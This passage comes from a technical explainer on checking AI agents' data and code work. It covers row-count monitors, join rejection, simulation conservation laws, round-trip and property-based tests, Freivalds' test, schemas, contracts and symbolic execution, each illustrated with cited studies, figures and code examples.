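An agent can only write a reconciliation check it has thought of, so some systems run these checks automatically, whatever code the agent writes.

Khurana's system has a monitor that compares the table going into each step with the table coming out, using fixed rules and no language model. It warns if a step loses at least 30% of the rows, increases them more than about fivefold, or raises the share of missing values by 20 percentage points or more. Losing 90% of the rows counts as critical. Khurana tuned these thresholds on 30 development tasks, partly to avoid false alarms on legitimate summaries, which shrink tables by design.

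One task was to average a geomagnetic index from three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements. The files had no header row, so pandas used the first measurements as column names, and the code then joined the tables on the wrong columns. If a value appears a times in one table's join column and b times in the other's, the join returns a × b rows for it. The code raised no exception and produced a valid table with plausible-looking columns.

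The system runs new code on small samples before the full data. On a sample of 100 rows, the monitor found that the join had expanded the table 260-fold and that missing values in the join column had risen by 45 points. The system diagnosed a faulty merge from these symptoms and rewrote the step with explicit column names, which passed on the next attempt.

This is one case study. Khurana's experiments with parts of the system switched off covered other components, so they don't show how often the monitor improves an answer. The threshold is also much weaker than a check by an agent that knows what the join is for. DAComp's faulty join turns two rows into three, a 1.5-fold increase that is well below the fivefold threshold. An agent that knows each account should appear once can require exactly two rows.

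RADAR, a system presented in *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), can reject an operation before it runs. The agent submits separate operations instead of one long script. There are eight types, including `Scan`, which loads a table, `Probe`, which inspects columns, `Query`, which runs SQL, and `Answer`, which submits the result. A `Query` must name its input tables and its output. After each operation, RADAR records observations such as the columns and row count, and uses them to check later operations that refer to the same tables.

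In one of the tasks, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. An agent without RADAR merged them without saying which rows belonged together, so every row of one ranking matched every row of the other. It delivered a tidy table of 25 rows. With invented table names, the choices are:

```
SELECT * FROM sales_top5, profit_top5;             -- RADAR rejects this
SELECT * FROM sales_top5 CROSS JOIN profit_top5;   -- all 25 pairs, on purpose
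SELECT * FROM sales_top5 JOIN profit_top5
  ON sales_top5.place = profit_top5.place;         -- 5 rows
```

RADAR had recorded five rows for each input, and the query had no join condition. RADAR rejected the merge before execution and required either a condition or an explicit statement that all combinations were wanted. The agent then paired the entries by rank. This rule covers only joins without a condition, so it would not catch DAComp's join, which uses `account_id`.

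RADAR also limits when it may reject something. Suppose an agent filters on `country = 'United States'`. If `Probe` has listed every value in the column and the list contains only USA and Canada, RADAR rejects the filter and returns the two values. If the agent has seen only a preview of the column, the same absence proves little, because "United States" may appear further down, and RADAR skips the check. With d as the number of distinct values in the column and L as the list that `Probe` returned, the list counts as complete only if:

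`0 < d <= limit and len(L) == len(set(L)) == d`

The rule avoids false alarms but lets some wrong filters pass. For the same reason, a join or filter that returns no rows triggers diagnostic information instead of a rejection, since an empty result is sometimes correct.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own work, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks from three benchmarks, using the same language model for both. They examined every run that scored zero and assigned each silent error to one main category.

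| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no delivered result | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Silent errors, as a share of deliveries | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, as a share of deliveries | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, as a share of deliveries | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The percentages imply about 80 fewer transformation errors and about 10 fewer scope errors. The system can compare a transformation's input with its output, so if a join turns five rows into 25, the row counts reveal it. A scope error is a choice of the wrong data, such as last year's orders when the question was about this year's. Every later step can still be correct, so that the kept and dropped rows add up, the regions sum to the total, and no key repeats. Finding the mistake requires comparing the filter with the question, which is written in ordinary language, and RADAR leaves that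 comparison to the agent. Its filter check can catch a year that doesn't occur in the data, but not a wrong year that does.

Checking also doesn't explain the whole fall from 405 to 289, because RADAR differs from DS-STAR in how it searches files and presents their contents. RADAR made 377 silent errors with its checks, feedback and automatic repairs all switched off, and 409 with its method of exploring files replaced by a list of basic file information. Better information about the data seems to have mattered at least as much as the checks, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rejections from that of feedback and repairs.

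### Conserved quantities in simulations

Simulations have conserved quantities of their own. In a model of a factory, every part that enters must either have left or still be inside:

`assert parts_created == parts_finished + parts_scrapped + parts_inside`

By Little's law, the average number of parts in a queueing system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a part spends there. If 12 parts arrive per hour and each stays half an hour, there are 6 parts inside on average. A program can count the parts at regular intervals, and the average count should match the rate multiplied by the time.

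Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, tested whether checks like these catch mistakes made by agents that build factory models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 built models from written descriptions in 18 tasks, which ranged from a single machine to complete production lines. A separate program compared each model with a reference model built by the researchers. Throughput and machine use had to agree within 5%, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15%.

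Simulated results vary from run to run, so the researchers ran each model 100 times and required the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margin. Two models with close averages therefore don't pass if the results are too noisy to rule out a gap larger than the margin. The researchers set the procedure so that a correct model would pass at least 95% of the time.

Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model, 6 ran out of tokens, and 30 were silent errors. The simulator's own gate, which requires a model to build and complete a short run without getting stuck, flagged none of the silent errors. The researchers wrote eight checks on a model's behaviour, including conservation of parts and Little's law. These flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models.

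Fifteen of those 16 detections caught the same mistake on the same task. The agent stopped two machines during the operator's break but forgot to stop the operator, who stayed assigned to a half-finished part and counted as busy. The resulting model put the operator's working time at 94% instead of 88%. No parts were lost and throughput was correct, so checking conservation of parts could not have revealed the error. A check that nobody is busy at a stopped station flagged all fifteen, with no false alarms. The sixteenth was luck, because a model with the wrong time unit happened to violate Little's law in a short run. The researchers wrote the checks after seeing how the agents had failed, and they call the results exploratory.

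The checks did not catch misreadings of the task. Nine attempts doubled a factory's demand because the prompt said that demand "has doubled", although the starting model already included the increase. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira class that prompt as ambiguous. Two attempts added an unrequested priority rule. The resulting models are internally consistent but describe a different factory from the one intended.

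Most of the false alarms came from Little's law, which holds exactly only when the run is long enough or the system starts and ends empty. Suppose a machine takes 12 minutes per part and starts the hour with 10 parts waiting. It finishes five parts, after 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 minutes, an average of 0.6 hours each. Little's law then predicts an average of 5 × 0.6 = 3 parts present, but the actual number falls from 10 to 6 during the hour and averages 8. The check fails even though the model is right, because the average time leaves out the parts still waiting at the end. A longer run shrinks this gap, while a wider tolerance only stops the check from reporting it.

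The researchers also planted 45 defects in correct models, such as wrong routes, units and capacities. The gate rejected 4, the eight checks caught 11, and comparison with the reference model caught 32. Every defect the checks caught was also caught by the gate or the comparison.

When an agent's figures disagree with a reference model's, the reference model may be the one that is wrong. In a larger test, agents rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop, for which experts had calculated 4.84 working days per finished product. Three agents that each wrote their own program got between 5.11 and 5.14. The total hours of work at the welder, the robot and the cutting station agreed in all the models, so the difference must have come from how the tasks waited for one another. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira went through the expert model stage by stage and found that one operation occupied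 the wrong crane. After this was corrected, the expert model gave 4.98 days, and nine new models that agents built from the corrected description came within 0.4% of that figure.

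## Round-trip checks: undoing an operation to see whether the input returns

A reconciliation check compares two routes to the same figure. If an operation has an inverse, the inverse provides the second route. An agent applies the operation, undoes it and compares the result with what it started from. The expected value is simply the original input. With f for the operation and g for its inverse, the property is that for every x in the domain:

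`g(f(x)) == x`

The usual pairs are encoding and decoding, saving and loading, and compressing and decompressing:

```
assert json.loads(json.dumps(order)) == order            # encode, decode

orders.to_parquet("orders.parquet")                      # save
assert pd.read_parquet("orders.parquet").equals(orders)  # load

assert zlib.decompress(zlib.compress(data)) == data      # compress, decompress
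```

The domain is the set of inputs for which the property should hold, and it is often narrower than it looks. JSON, a common text format for structured data, allows only text as keys. Python therefore encodes the dictionary `{1: "a"}` with a text key, and decoding returns `{"1": "a"}`, so the assertion fails. This is a bug only if the program uses numeric keys.

The property also requires f to give different outputs for different inputs. Python turns `{1: "a"}` and `{"1": "a"}` into the same JSON text, so no decoder can tell which one it came from.

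### Why the reverse order often fails

It is tempting to test the other order as well, `f(g(y)) == y`, starting from encoded data. This often fails when nothing is wrong:

```
text = '{"a":1}'
json.dumps(json.loads(text))     # gives '{"a": 1}', with a space
```

Both texts mean the same thing, but Python writes only the one with the space. An encoded value is canonical if f can output it. If g(f(x)) = x for every x, then f(g(y)) = y exactly when y is canonical. If y is canonical, then y = f(x) for some x, so f(g(y)) = f(g(f(x))) = f(x) = y. If y isn't canonical, f(g(y)) can't equal y, because f never outputs y.

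In the zlib library, compression levels 1 and 9 produce different bytes for the same data. Both outputs decompress correctly, but decompressing the level 1 output and recompressing it at level 9 doesn't return the level 1 bytes.

There is also a weaker form, which encodes, decodes and encodes again:

`f(g(f(x))) == f(x)`

For an operation f and its inverse g, a weaker form of the check g(f(x)) = x is f(g(f(x))) = f(x). The weaker check passes whenever the original does, provided f always gives the same output for the same input. A file format that records the time of saving fails the weaker check even when the data come back intact. The weaker check can also pass when the original fails. For example, encoding the dictionary `{1: "a"}` as JSON and decoding it gives a dictionary with a text key, but encoding that dictionary produces the same JSON text. The weaker check suits operations that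 tidy their input on purpose, and objects that are hard to compare directly but easy to compare once encoded.

### A postal code that loses its zero

Suppose the shop's agent saves a customer table as a CSV file, a plain text format with commas between the values, and a later step loads it:

```
before = pd.DataFrame({"customer": ["Ana", "Ben"],
                       "zip": ["02139", "60614"]})
before.to_csv("customers.csv", index=False)
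after = pd.read_csv("customers.csv")
assert after.equals(before)
```

The assertion fails because a CSV file doesn't record types. The file contains 02139, but pandas infers that a column of digits holds numbers and loads 2139.

| Customer | Original | In the file | After loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | `"02139"` | `02139` | `2139` |
| Ben | `"60614"` | `60614` | `60614` |

A bare `AssertionError` doesn't show any of this. Replacing the last line with `pd.testing.assert_frame_equal(after, before)` gives a message that names the `zip` column and its types, text before and integer after. Without the check, the mistake would raise no exception, and a search for customers with `after["zip"] == "02139"` would return no rows.

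The error occurs on loading, so the repair belongs there:

`after = pd.read_csv("customers.csv", dtype={"zip": str})`

Comparing both columns as numbers would also make the assertion pass, but the leading zero would still be missing. If the agent starts the round trip from the table it has already loaded, the check passes because the zero was lost before the check began, and 2139 comes back unchanged.

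### Errors that a round trip misses

A mistake in both directions can cancel out. These two functions should use 100, since there are 100 cents in a dollar:

```
def to_cents(dollars):  return round(dollars * 1000)
def from_cents(cents):  return cents / 1000

assert from_cents(to_cents(4.00)) == 4.00       # passes
assert to_cents(4.00) == 400                    # fails
```

Any other program that reads the stored 4000 as cents will charge 40 dollars. Any reversible mistake p can pass a round-trip check in the same way. The faulty encoder computes p(f(x)), the faulty decoder undoes p before applying g, and the result is x again. Either one known pair of input and output, as in the last line above, or a decoder that somebody else wrote is enough to catch the mistake in this example.

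A round-trip check can pass even when the operation does nothing. If `compress` and `decompress` both return their input unchanged, the round trip succeeds, so the agent also has to check that `compress` shortens the data, for instance with `assert len(compress(b"a" * 1000)) < 1000`. Similarly, if `load` returns a copy that the program still holds in memory, the check passes even if `save` never wrote the file. Loading in a fresh process avoids this.

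The comparison itself can go wrong if f changes its input:

```
def encode(rows):
    rows.sort()                  # reorders the caller's own list
    return json.dumps(rows)

rows = [3, 1, 2]
assert json.loads(encode(rows)) == rows      # passes
```

`rows` is already `[1, 2, 3]` by the time Python makes the comparison. The agent has to copy the list before calling `encode`, then compare the result with the copy.

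A round-trip check can pass because the tested inputs don't include one that fails. By default, `read_csv` treats the text "NA" as a missing value. A customer table with the country codes US and DE is unchanged after being written to a CSV file and read back, but Namibia's code, NA, comes back as a missing value. NumPy's `fftshift` swaps the two halves of an array. Applying it twice to `[0, 1, 2, 3]` returns the original, but on `[0, 1, 2]` the first call gives `[2, 0, 1]` and the second gives `[1, 2, 0]`. The inverse is a separate function, `ifftshift`, and a test with only even lengths wouldn't catch code that used `fftshift` in its place.

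A round trip also tests the decoder only on data that the encoder wrote, so it doesn't show how the decoder handles a damaged file or a valid file from another program.

Some operations lose information on purpose, so an exact round-trip check raises a false alarm. For example, 12.40 dollars can't be recovered from a report that rounds it to 12. The agent can allow for the intended loss with `abs(g(f(x)) - x) <= 0.5`. The weaker check `f(g(f(x))) == f(x)` would also pass, since 12 stays 12 when rounded again, but it would also accept a broken function that turns every amount into 0.

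### Checking an answer for less than it cost

The inverse is sometimes much cheaper to run than the operation, so an agent can check a long calculation without repeating it. Solving equations is the standard case. Take 2x + y = 5 and x + 3y = 10, with the proposed solution x = 1 and y = 3. Substituting gives 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 + 9 = 10, so the solution is right. In NumPy the same check for any number of equations is:

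```
x = np.linalg.solve(A, b)
assert np.allclose(A @ x, b)
```

Solving n equations by elimination takes about n³/3 multiplications, and substituting takes n². For 1,000 equations, that is about 333 million against 1 million.

The check needs a tolerance because computers round, but an answer that nearly satisfies the equations can still be far from the correct one. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.000001y = 2.000001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. The wrong answer x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.000001, well within the default tolerance of `allclose`. The two lines are nearly parallel, so a point on one line can be far from where they cross and still be very close to the other line.

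Freivalds' test, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, is a fast randomized check for matrix multiplication. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test instead draws a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications.

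```
def product_is_right(A, B, C, k=20):        # integer matrices
    for _ in range(k):
        r = np.random.randint(0, 2, size=C.shape[1])
        if not np.array_equal(A @ (B @ r), C @ r):
            return False
    return True
```

The inner brackets matter, because `(A @ B) @ r` would compute the full product that the test is meant to avoid. Here is a case with one wrong entry, where the 51 should be 50:

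```
A = [1 2]     B = [5 6]     C = [19 22]
    [3 4]         [7 8]         [43 51]
```

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

Each vector is equally likely, so one trial misses this error with probability 1/2, and no wrong matrix is missed more often. To see why, let D = AB - C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then d·r_j + s, where s depends only on the other entries of r. Once those are drawn, entry i is s if r_j is 0 and s + d if r_j is 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely values of r_j reveals the error.

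With k independent vectors, the probability of missing an error is at most 2^-k, so 20 trials bring it below one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the ordinary product. Below about 60 × 60, the 20 trials take more multiplications than recomputing the product.

A correct integer product always passes. With decimal numbers, the comparison needs a tolerance, and the guarantee no longer covers errors smaller than that tolerance. The vector must be random because a fixed vector of ones would compare the total of each row, and two errors that cancel within a row would pass every time.

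### Round trips as property-based tests

To try a round trip on many inputs, an agent can write it as a property-based test, which in Python usually means using a library called Hypothesis. Etemadi, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Property-based Test Generation for Guardrailing Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide such a test into a generator that produces inputs, a body that runs the code, and an assertion. All three appear in this test of two hand-written functions for lines of comma-separated text:

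```
def encode(fields):  return ",".join(fields)
def decode(line):    return line.split(",")

@given(st.lists(st.text()))                      # generator
def test_round_trip(fields):
    result = decode(encode(fields))              # body
    assert result == fields                      # assertion
```

By default Hypothesis tries 100 lists, and when one fails it looks for a smaller one that also fails. Here that would be the empty list, which encodes to an empty string and comes back as `[""]`, a list with one empty field. If the agent excludes empty lists because it decides they never occur, the next counterexample is `[","]`, which comes back as two empty fields. Each exclusion is correct only if the real data contains no such input. Excluding commas too would make the test pass, but "Boston, MA" is an ordinary field.

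Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, tested how well Claude Code writes property-based tests on its own. Following a long prompt, the agent reads the code and its documentation, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests, runs them, and decides whether each failure is a bug or a false alarm. After a false alarm, it revises the test. The prompt lists round trips such as `decode(encode(x)) = x` and inverse operations such as push and pop as properties to look for. The prompt's example test takes the square root of a number, squares the result and checks that it matches the original number. Under the prompt's rules, the agent may test only properties that the code is claimed to have.

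Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. They chose 15 from the standard library and 15 popular ones from elsewhere, and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent worked through 933 modules and wrote 984 bug reports, at an average cost of $5.56 each.

Claude scored all 984 reports, and two of the researchers then judged 50 drawn at random from the top 80%. They considered 56% of these valid bugs, with a 95% interval of 42% to 70%, and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. The share of valid bugs among all 984 is probably lower, since the sample left out the worst-scoring fifth. The two judges' initial agreement was low (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so whether something counts as a bug was often debatable. A stricter scoring scheme gave 21 reports full marks, and 18 of those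 were valid.

One of the bugs came from a round trip. A function in a package for Amazon's cloud splits a dictionary into chunks, and the agent tested whether merging the chunks restores the original. It doesn't:

```
list(slice_dictionary({"0": 0, "00": 0}, chunk_size=1))
# [{"0": 0}, {"0": 0}]       should be [{"0": 0}, {"00": 0}]
```

The function restarted from the beginning for every chunk. A check that counted entries would have passed, because two entries went in and two came out. A round-trip check would also have passed on any dictionary small enough to fit in one chunk. The maintainers merged a patch.

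Some operations have no inverse, but the agent can still test that different inputs give different outputs. It ran this test on a function that computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and found that every list had the same hash. The code sorted the list with Python's `.sort()`, which returns `None`, and then hashed `None` instead of the list. The agent's test was too strict, though, because even the patched function sorts the items before hashing them. `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]` therefore still share a hash, and the test would fail on that pair.

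False alarms often arose because the agent misunderstood what the code was for. The agent reported that the Python date package `dateutil` sometimes puts Easter on a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function offers dates in different calendars. The test in that report couldn't have detected the problem, because its assertions are inside a `try` block followed by `except Exception: pass`, which also suppresses failed assertions. The evidence came from a separate script that printed the dates.

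Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, took the same agent beyond Python packages, using the newer Claude Opus 5 for most of the work. Their ten programs are two machine learning libraries, two engines that serve language models, two databases, two compilers, and the system programs OpenSSH and cronie. For the databases, compilers and system programs, they wrote short connecting programs that let a test start the software and read its output. The agent still had to write valid database queries, configuration files and C programs as inputs.

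They sent 180 bug reports to maintainers. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised them. Of the remaining 136, maintainers have confirmed 65, fixed 23 of those, and rejected 3. They have not answered the other 68. Of the 180 reports, 24 were of crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The rest were of wrong results, which a test can detect only by checking the output against something known about the correct result.

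The low rejection rate doesn't measure how often the agent is right, because a second agent first discarded likely false alarms and the researchers reproduced every remaining bug before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 raw test failures, only 9 were real bugs.

Round trips were rare in the agent's tests. Naziri and colleagues had a language model classify 500 of the 2,622 tests by their main check, and only 3.5% (after weighting) applied an operation and then its inverse. Another 41% compared the output with a second run or another implementation. For cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule, a test might check that `@weekly` behaves like `0 0 * * 0`, since the manual describes them as equivalent. Most features of a compiler or a scheduler have no inverse to test, which probably explains much of the difference. The 3.5% excludes tests in which a round trip was a secondary check.

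The final tests can leave out failures that the agent found earlier. While testing PyTorch's version of `ifftshift`, the agent reported a failure for calls with no dimensions to rearrange. Its finished test no longer generates such calls, so anyone who ran only that test would see it pass. Naziri and colleagues therefore recommend that testing agents record which inputs they exclude.

### A round trip proved for every input

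In early 2026, AI agents went beyond sampled inputs and proved a round trip for a real compression format. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs about them, describes the project. According to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean with little human guidance. The Lean version passed the original library's test suite, and Claude then proved a round-trip theorem about it. In Python notation, the theorem is:

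`decompress(compress(data, level)) == data`

The theorem covers every compression level and all data smaller than one gigabyte, and it includes the claim that decompression succeeds. De Moura calls the size limit an artefact of how the agent built the proof, and expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

The theorem alone doesn't show that the program implements zlib. It would also hold for a pair of functions that leave the data unchanged, or for a private format that no other program can read. The test suite and separate proofs about parts of the format provide evidence that the Lean version works with other people's files.

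kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break the result. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and let the agent attack it with fuzzers. After about 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, but two faults elsewhere.

One bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. On a 64-bit machine, this sum wraps around to zero at 2^64, so a request for 2^64 - 1 bytes reserves only 23, and the program can then write past the end of that space. Every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct, so the theorem couldn't reveal the bug. When the post appeared, a fix was awaiting review.

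The other fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which the agents had not proved anything about. A ZIP file records how large its contents are, and the code used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. A round-trip theorem about archives probably wouldn't have caught this either, because a round trip only reads archives the program wrote itself, and those record the correct sizes.

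The blog post also describes decompression as "exactly the inverse" of compression, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. Compressed files made at different compression levels can decompress to the same data, so recompressing that data can't reproduce all of them.

### Measuring damage with reversible edits

A round trip can also measure how much an operation damages its input, even without a correct output to compare with. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used this to test language models on document editing in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, sheet music and crystal structures. For each they wrote pairs of instructions that undo each other. One pair asks the model to split a ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back into one in date order. The model gets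 each instruction in a fresh session, so it can't copy the original from memory.

The comparison can't be exact, because a recipe with 0.2 kg of butter is equivalent to one with 200 g. A program for each field therefore converts both documents to a common structure, similar to a canonical form, and then scores their similarity from 0 to 100%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but reordering the ingredients doesn't affect it.

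Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips, which makes 20 edits, and tested 19 models. On average the documents lost half their content by this measure. These are some of the scores:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% |

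Newer models have replaced these, so the exact scores are probably out of date. The last two rows show that one round trip poorly predicts performance on a long job. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 are almost equal after one round trip and 16 points apart after ten. Most of the loss came from a few bad edits rather than gradual decline, with about 80% of it occurring in round trips that lost at least 10 points each. Python code was the exception among the 52 fields, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

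Giving the models tools to read and write files and run code made the results slightly worse. GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without, and the four models tested this way lost an average of 6 points. Laban and colleagues used a basic scaffold, and the models often rewrote whole files by hand when they could have edited them with code. The experiment doesn't test what happens if an agent checks its edits.

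For many edits, such a check needs no model. If the agent has split the ledger into a dictionary of lists, code can put the pieces back together:

```
merged = [entry for part in by_category.values() for entry in part]
assert sorted(merged) == sorted(ledger)
```

Merging the categorized entries and comparing the result with the original catches a lost, repeated or altered entry right away, and the merge doesn't introduce errors of its own. The check can't catch an entry in the wrong category, because merging discards the categories. If the agent files the rent under travel, the rent still comes back intact. The benchmark's score has the same limitation, since it measures whether the content survives both edits, not whether the first edit followed its instruction. A model that made no edits would get a perfect score, so Laban and colleagues checked separately that the models attempted the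 edits.

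## Types, schemas and contracts

Types, schemas and contracts are rules, written in advance, about what a valid result looks like. They catch only the mistakes that make a result break those rules. For example, a rule might require the category of each ledger entry to come from the shop's list. Rent filed under travel would still pass, because travel is on the list. Merging the ledger back together can't reveal this mistake either.

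### What a schema checks

A type limits what kind of value something can be, such as text or a whole number. Python lets programmers declare types, as in `def total(amounts: list[int]) -> int`, but does not enforce them when the program runs. A separate program called a static type checker, such as mypy, reads the code beforehand and reports calls that conflict with the declared types.

A schema describes a whole record: its fields, their types and the values they may take. This one, in the widely used JSON Schema format, is for one line of the shop's revenue report:

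```
schema = {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
        "region":  {"enum": ["North", "South", "East", "West"]},
        "revenue": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
        "orders":  {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    },
    "required": ["region", "revenue", "orders"],
    "additionalProperties": False,
}
jsonschema.validate(record, schema)
```

| Region | Revenue | Orders | Result |
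|---|---|---|---|
| `"South"` | `"250"` | 1 | fails, revenue is text |
| `"Suoth"` | 250 | 1 | fails, not a permitted region |
| `"South"` | -250 | 1 | fails, below the minimum |
| `"South"` | 250 | absent | fails, a required field is missing |
| `"South"` | 500 | 2 | passes, but the order counts twice |
| `"North"` | 250 | 1 | passes, but the region is wrong |
| `"South"` | 250 | 1 | passes, and is right |

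The last two rules in the schema are easy to leave out. Listing a field under `properties` doesn't make it compulsory, so without `required` the empty record `{}` would pass. Without `additionalProperties`, a record could contain extra fields, including a misspelt version of an optional one.

The validator does not read the orders, so it cannot detect that 500 should be 250. It also accepts a wrong figure from a tool if the format is right. RADAR's typed operations have the same limit, since a `Query` can fit its type and still join the wrong rows.

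Checks of form can let through many wrong results. In the factory trial described earlier, 13% of the models that agents delivered were wrong. All the wrong models had passed the simulator's gate, which, like a schema, doesn't test whether the results are right.

Types catch more when they carry meaning. Suppose a function charges a customer in cents:

```
Cents = NewType("Cents", int)
Dollars = NewType("Dollars", int)

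def charge(amount: Cents): ...

charge(Dollars(40))        # mypy reports an error
```

If both amounts were plain `int`, mypy would accept the call and the customer would pay 40 cents. Only the static checker can detect the mistake, because `NewType` returns the number unchanged at runtime. The types also can't detect a mix-up between two amounts in cents, such as a price and its tax.

A value can also pass a check of its type and format and still break the code that uses it. Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, found this example in Apache Superset, a data dashboard:

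```
if value.isdigit():
    return int(value)
```

Python counts the superscript string `"²"` as a digit, so it passes a digit check, but `int("²")` then raises an exception and the user gets a server error. One tool found 221 bugs in web applications, mostly of this sort, where the code accepts a value of the right type and a later line assumes more about it. Most of these bugs cause crashes, so they aren't silent errors.

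### A postcondition that a wrong function meets

A contract can relate the output to the input, which the schema above cannot do. Here is a function that sorts order amounts, with a precondition and a postcondition:

```
def sort_amounts(amounts):
    assert all(a == a for a in amounts)                      # precondition
    result = sorted(set(amounts))
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))   # postcondition
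    return result
```

The precondition excludes missing amounts. Pandas usually marks these as NaN, a value that is not equal to itself and cannot be ordered. The postcondition requires that no amount is larger than the next one.

The function has a bug, because `set` removes repeated amounts. Given `[250, 100, 250]`, it returns `[100, 250]`, and one order of 250 disappears. The postcondition passes, since the shorter list is in order. The missing condition is that the output has the same elements as the input, each the same number of times:

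`assert Counter(result) == Counter(amounts)`

Weaker versions of this condition still let wrong outputs through. For the same input, the checks give:

| Output | In order | Same length | Same distinct values | Same counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| `[100, 250]` | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| `[0, 0, 0]` | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| `[100, 100, 250]` | passes | passes | passes | fails |
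| `[250, 100, 250]` | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| `[100, 250, 250]` | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Checking the counts alone would accept the unsorted input. Checking both order and counts leaves only one possible output.

### Searching for inputs that break a contract

The assertions in `sort_amounts` test only the lists that somebody passes to the function. Symbolic execution searches for inputs that break a contract. It runs the code with symbols in place of numbers, records the condition at each branch, and asks a constraint solver for values that would violate the contract. CrossHair is a tool that does this for Python. In this invented function, amounts are in cents, and orders over 50 dollars get an extra 10 dollars off:

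```
def balance(subtotal: int, discount: int) -> int:
    """
    pre: 0 <= discount <= subtotal
    post: __return__ >= 0
    """
    if subtotal > 5000:
        discount += 1000
    return subtotal - discount
```

With s for the subtotal and d for the discount, there are two paths:

| Path | Known conditions | Violation to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no extra discount | 0 ≤ d ≤ s, s ≤ 5000 | s - d < 0 | impossible |
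| extra discount | 0 ≤ d ≤ s, s > 5000 | s - d - 1000 < 0 | s = 5001, d = 5001 |

The second row gives a concrete counterexample, an order for which the shop would owe the customer 10 dollars.

Such a search is rarely possible in large applications, because their functions usually have no contracts and many read a database, which the solver can't follow. Granberry and colleagues used agents running Claude Opus 5.5 to supply both missing parts for 5,406 functions in eleven open-source web applications.

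The agent first writes a stand-in for the database. When a function fetches an order, the stand-in returns a symbolic order constrained by rules the agent found in the database schema, such as a maximum name length. CrossHair could execute 4.5% of the functions on its own, 29.5% after each application's web framework had started normally, and 81% with the agent's stand-ins.

The agent then writes the contracts. It infers each function's purpose from names, documentation and the code that uses the result, because a contract that only restated the function's body would pass even if the body were wrong. It also notes functions that already look defective.

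CrossHair next searches for violations, with 30 seconds per condition and no language model. A violation may come from a bug, but the contract may also be too strict, or the stand-in may have returned a row that the real database could never hold. A separate agent therefore reads the code, contract and error for each finding and decides where the fault lies. It also judges the functions that looked defective earlier.

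Finally, an agent writes an ordinary test for each bug that remains after the audit. The test calls the unmodified function with concrete values. If it reproduces the bug, a second test tries to trigger the same failure through the running application.

CrossHair reported violations in 2,113 functions, and most were not bugs:

| Verdict | Functions |
|---|---|
| Real bug | 241 |
| False alarm | 1,281 |
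| Artefact of the tool, filtered out before the audit | 562 |
| Failure inside an installed library | 29 |

CrossHair's findings led to 221 bugs that a test reproduced. Another 829 reproduced bugs came from functions that the agent had flagged while writing contracts, without any symbolic search. One bug that a postcondition exposed was in the code of a customer database. The contract required the exchange rate of the home currency to be 1, but the code assigned that 1 to the wrong field:

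```
if self.is_state_currency:
    self.is_state_currency = 1.0     # should be rate_to_state_currency
```

Granberry and colleagues also had the same model look for bugs by reading the same files, without contracts or symbolic execution:

| | Pipeline | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|
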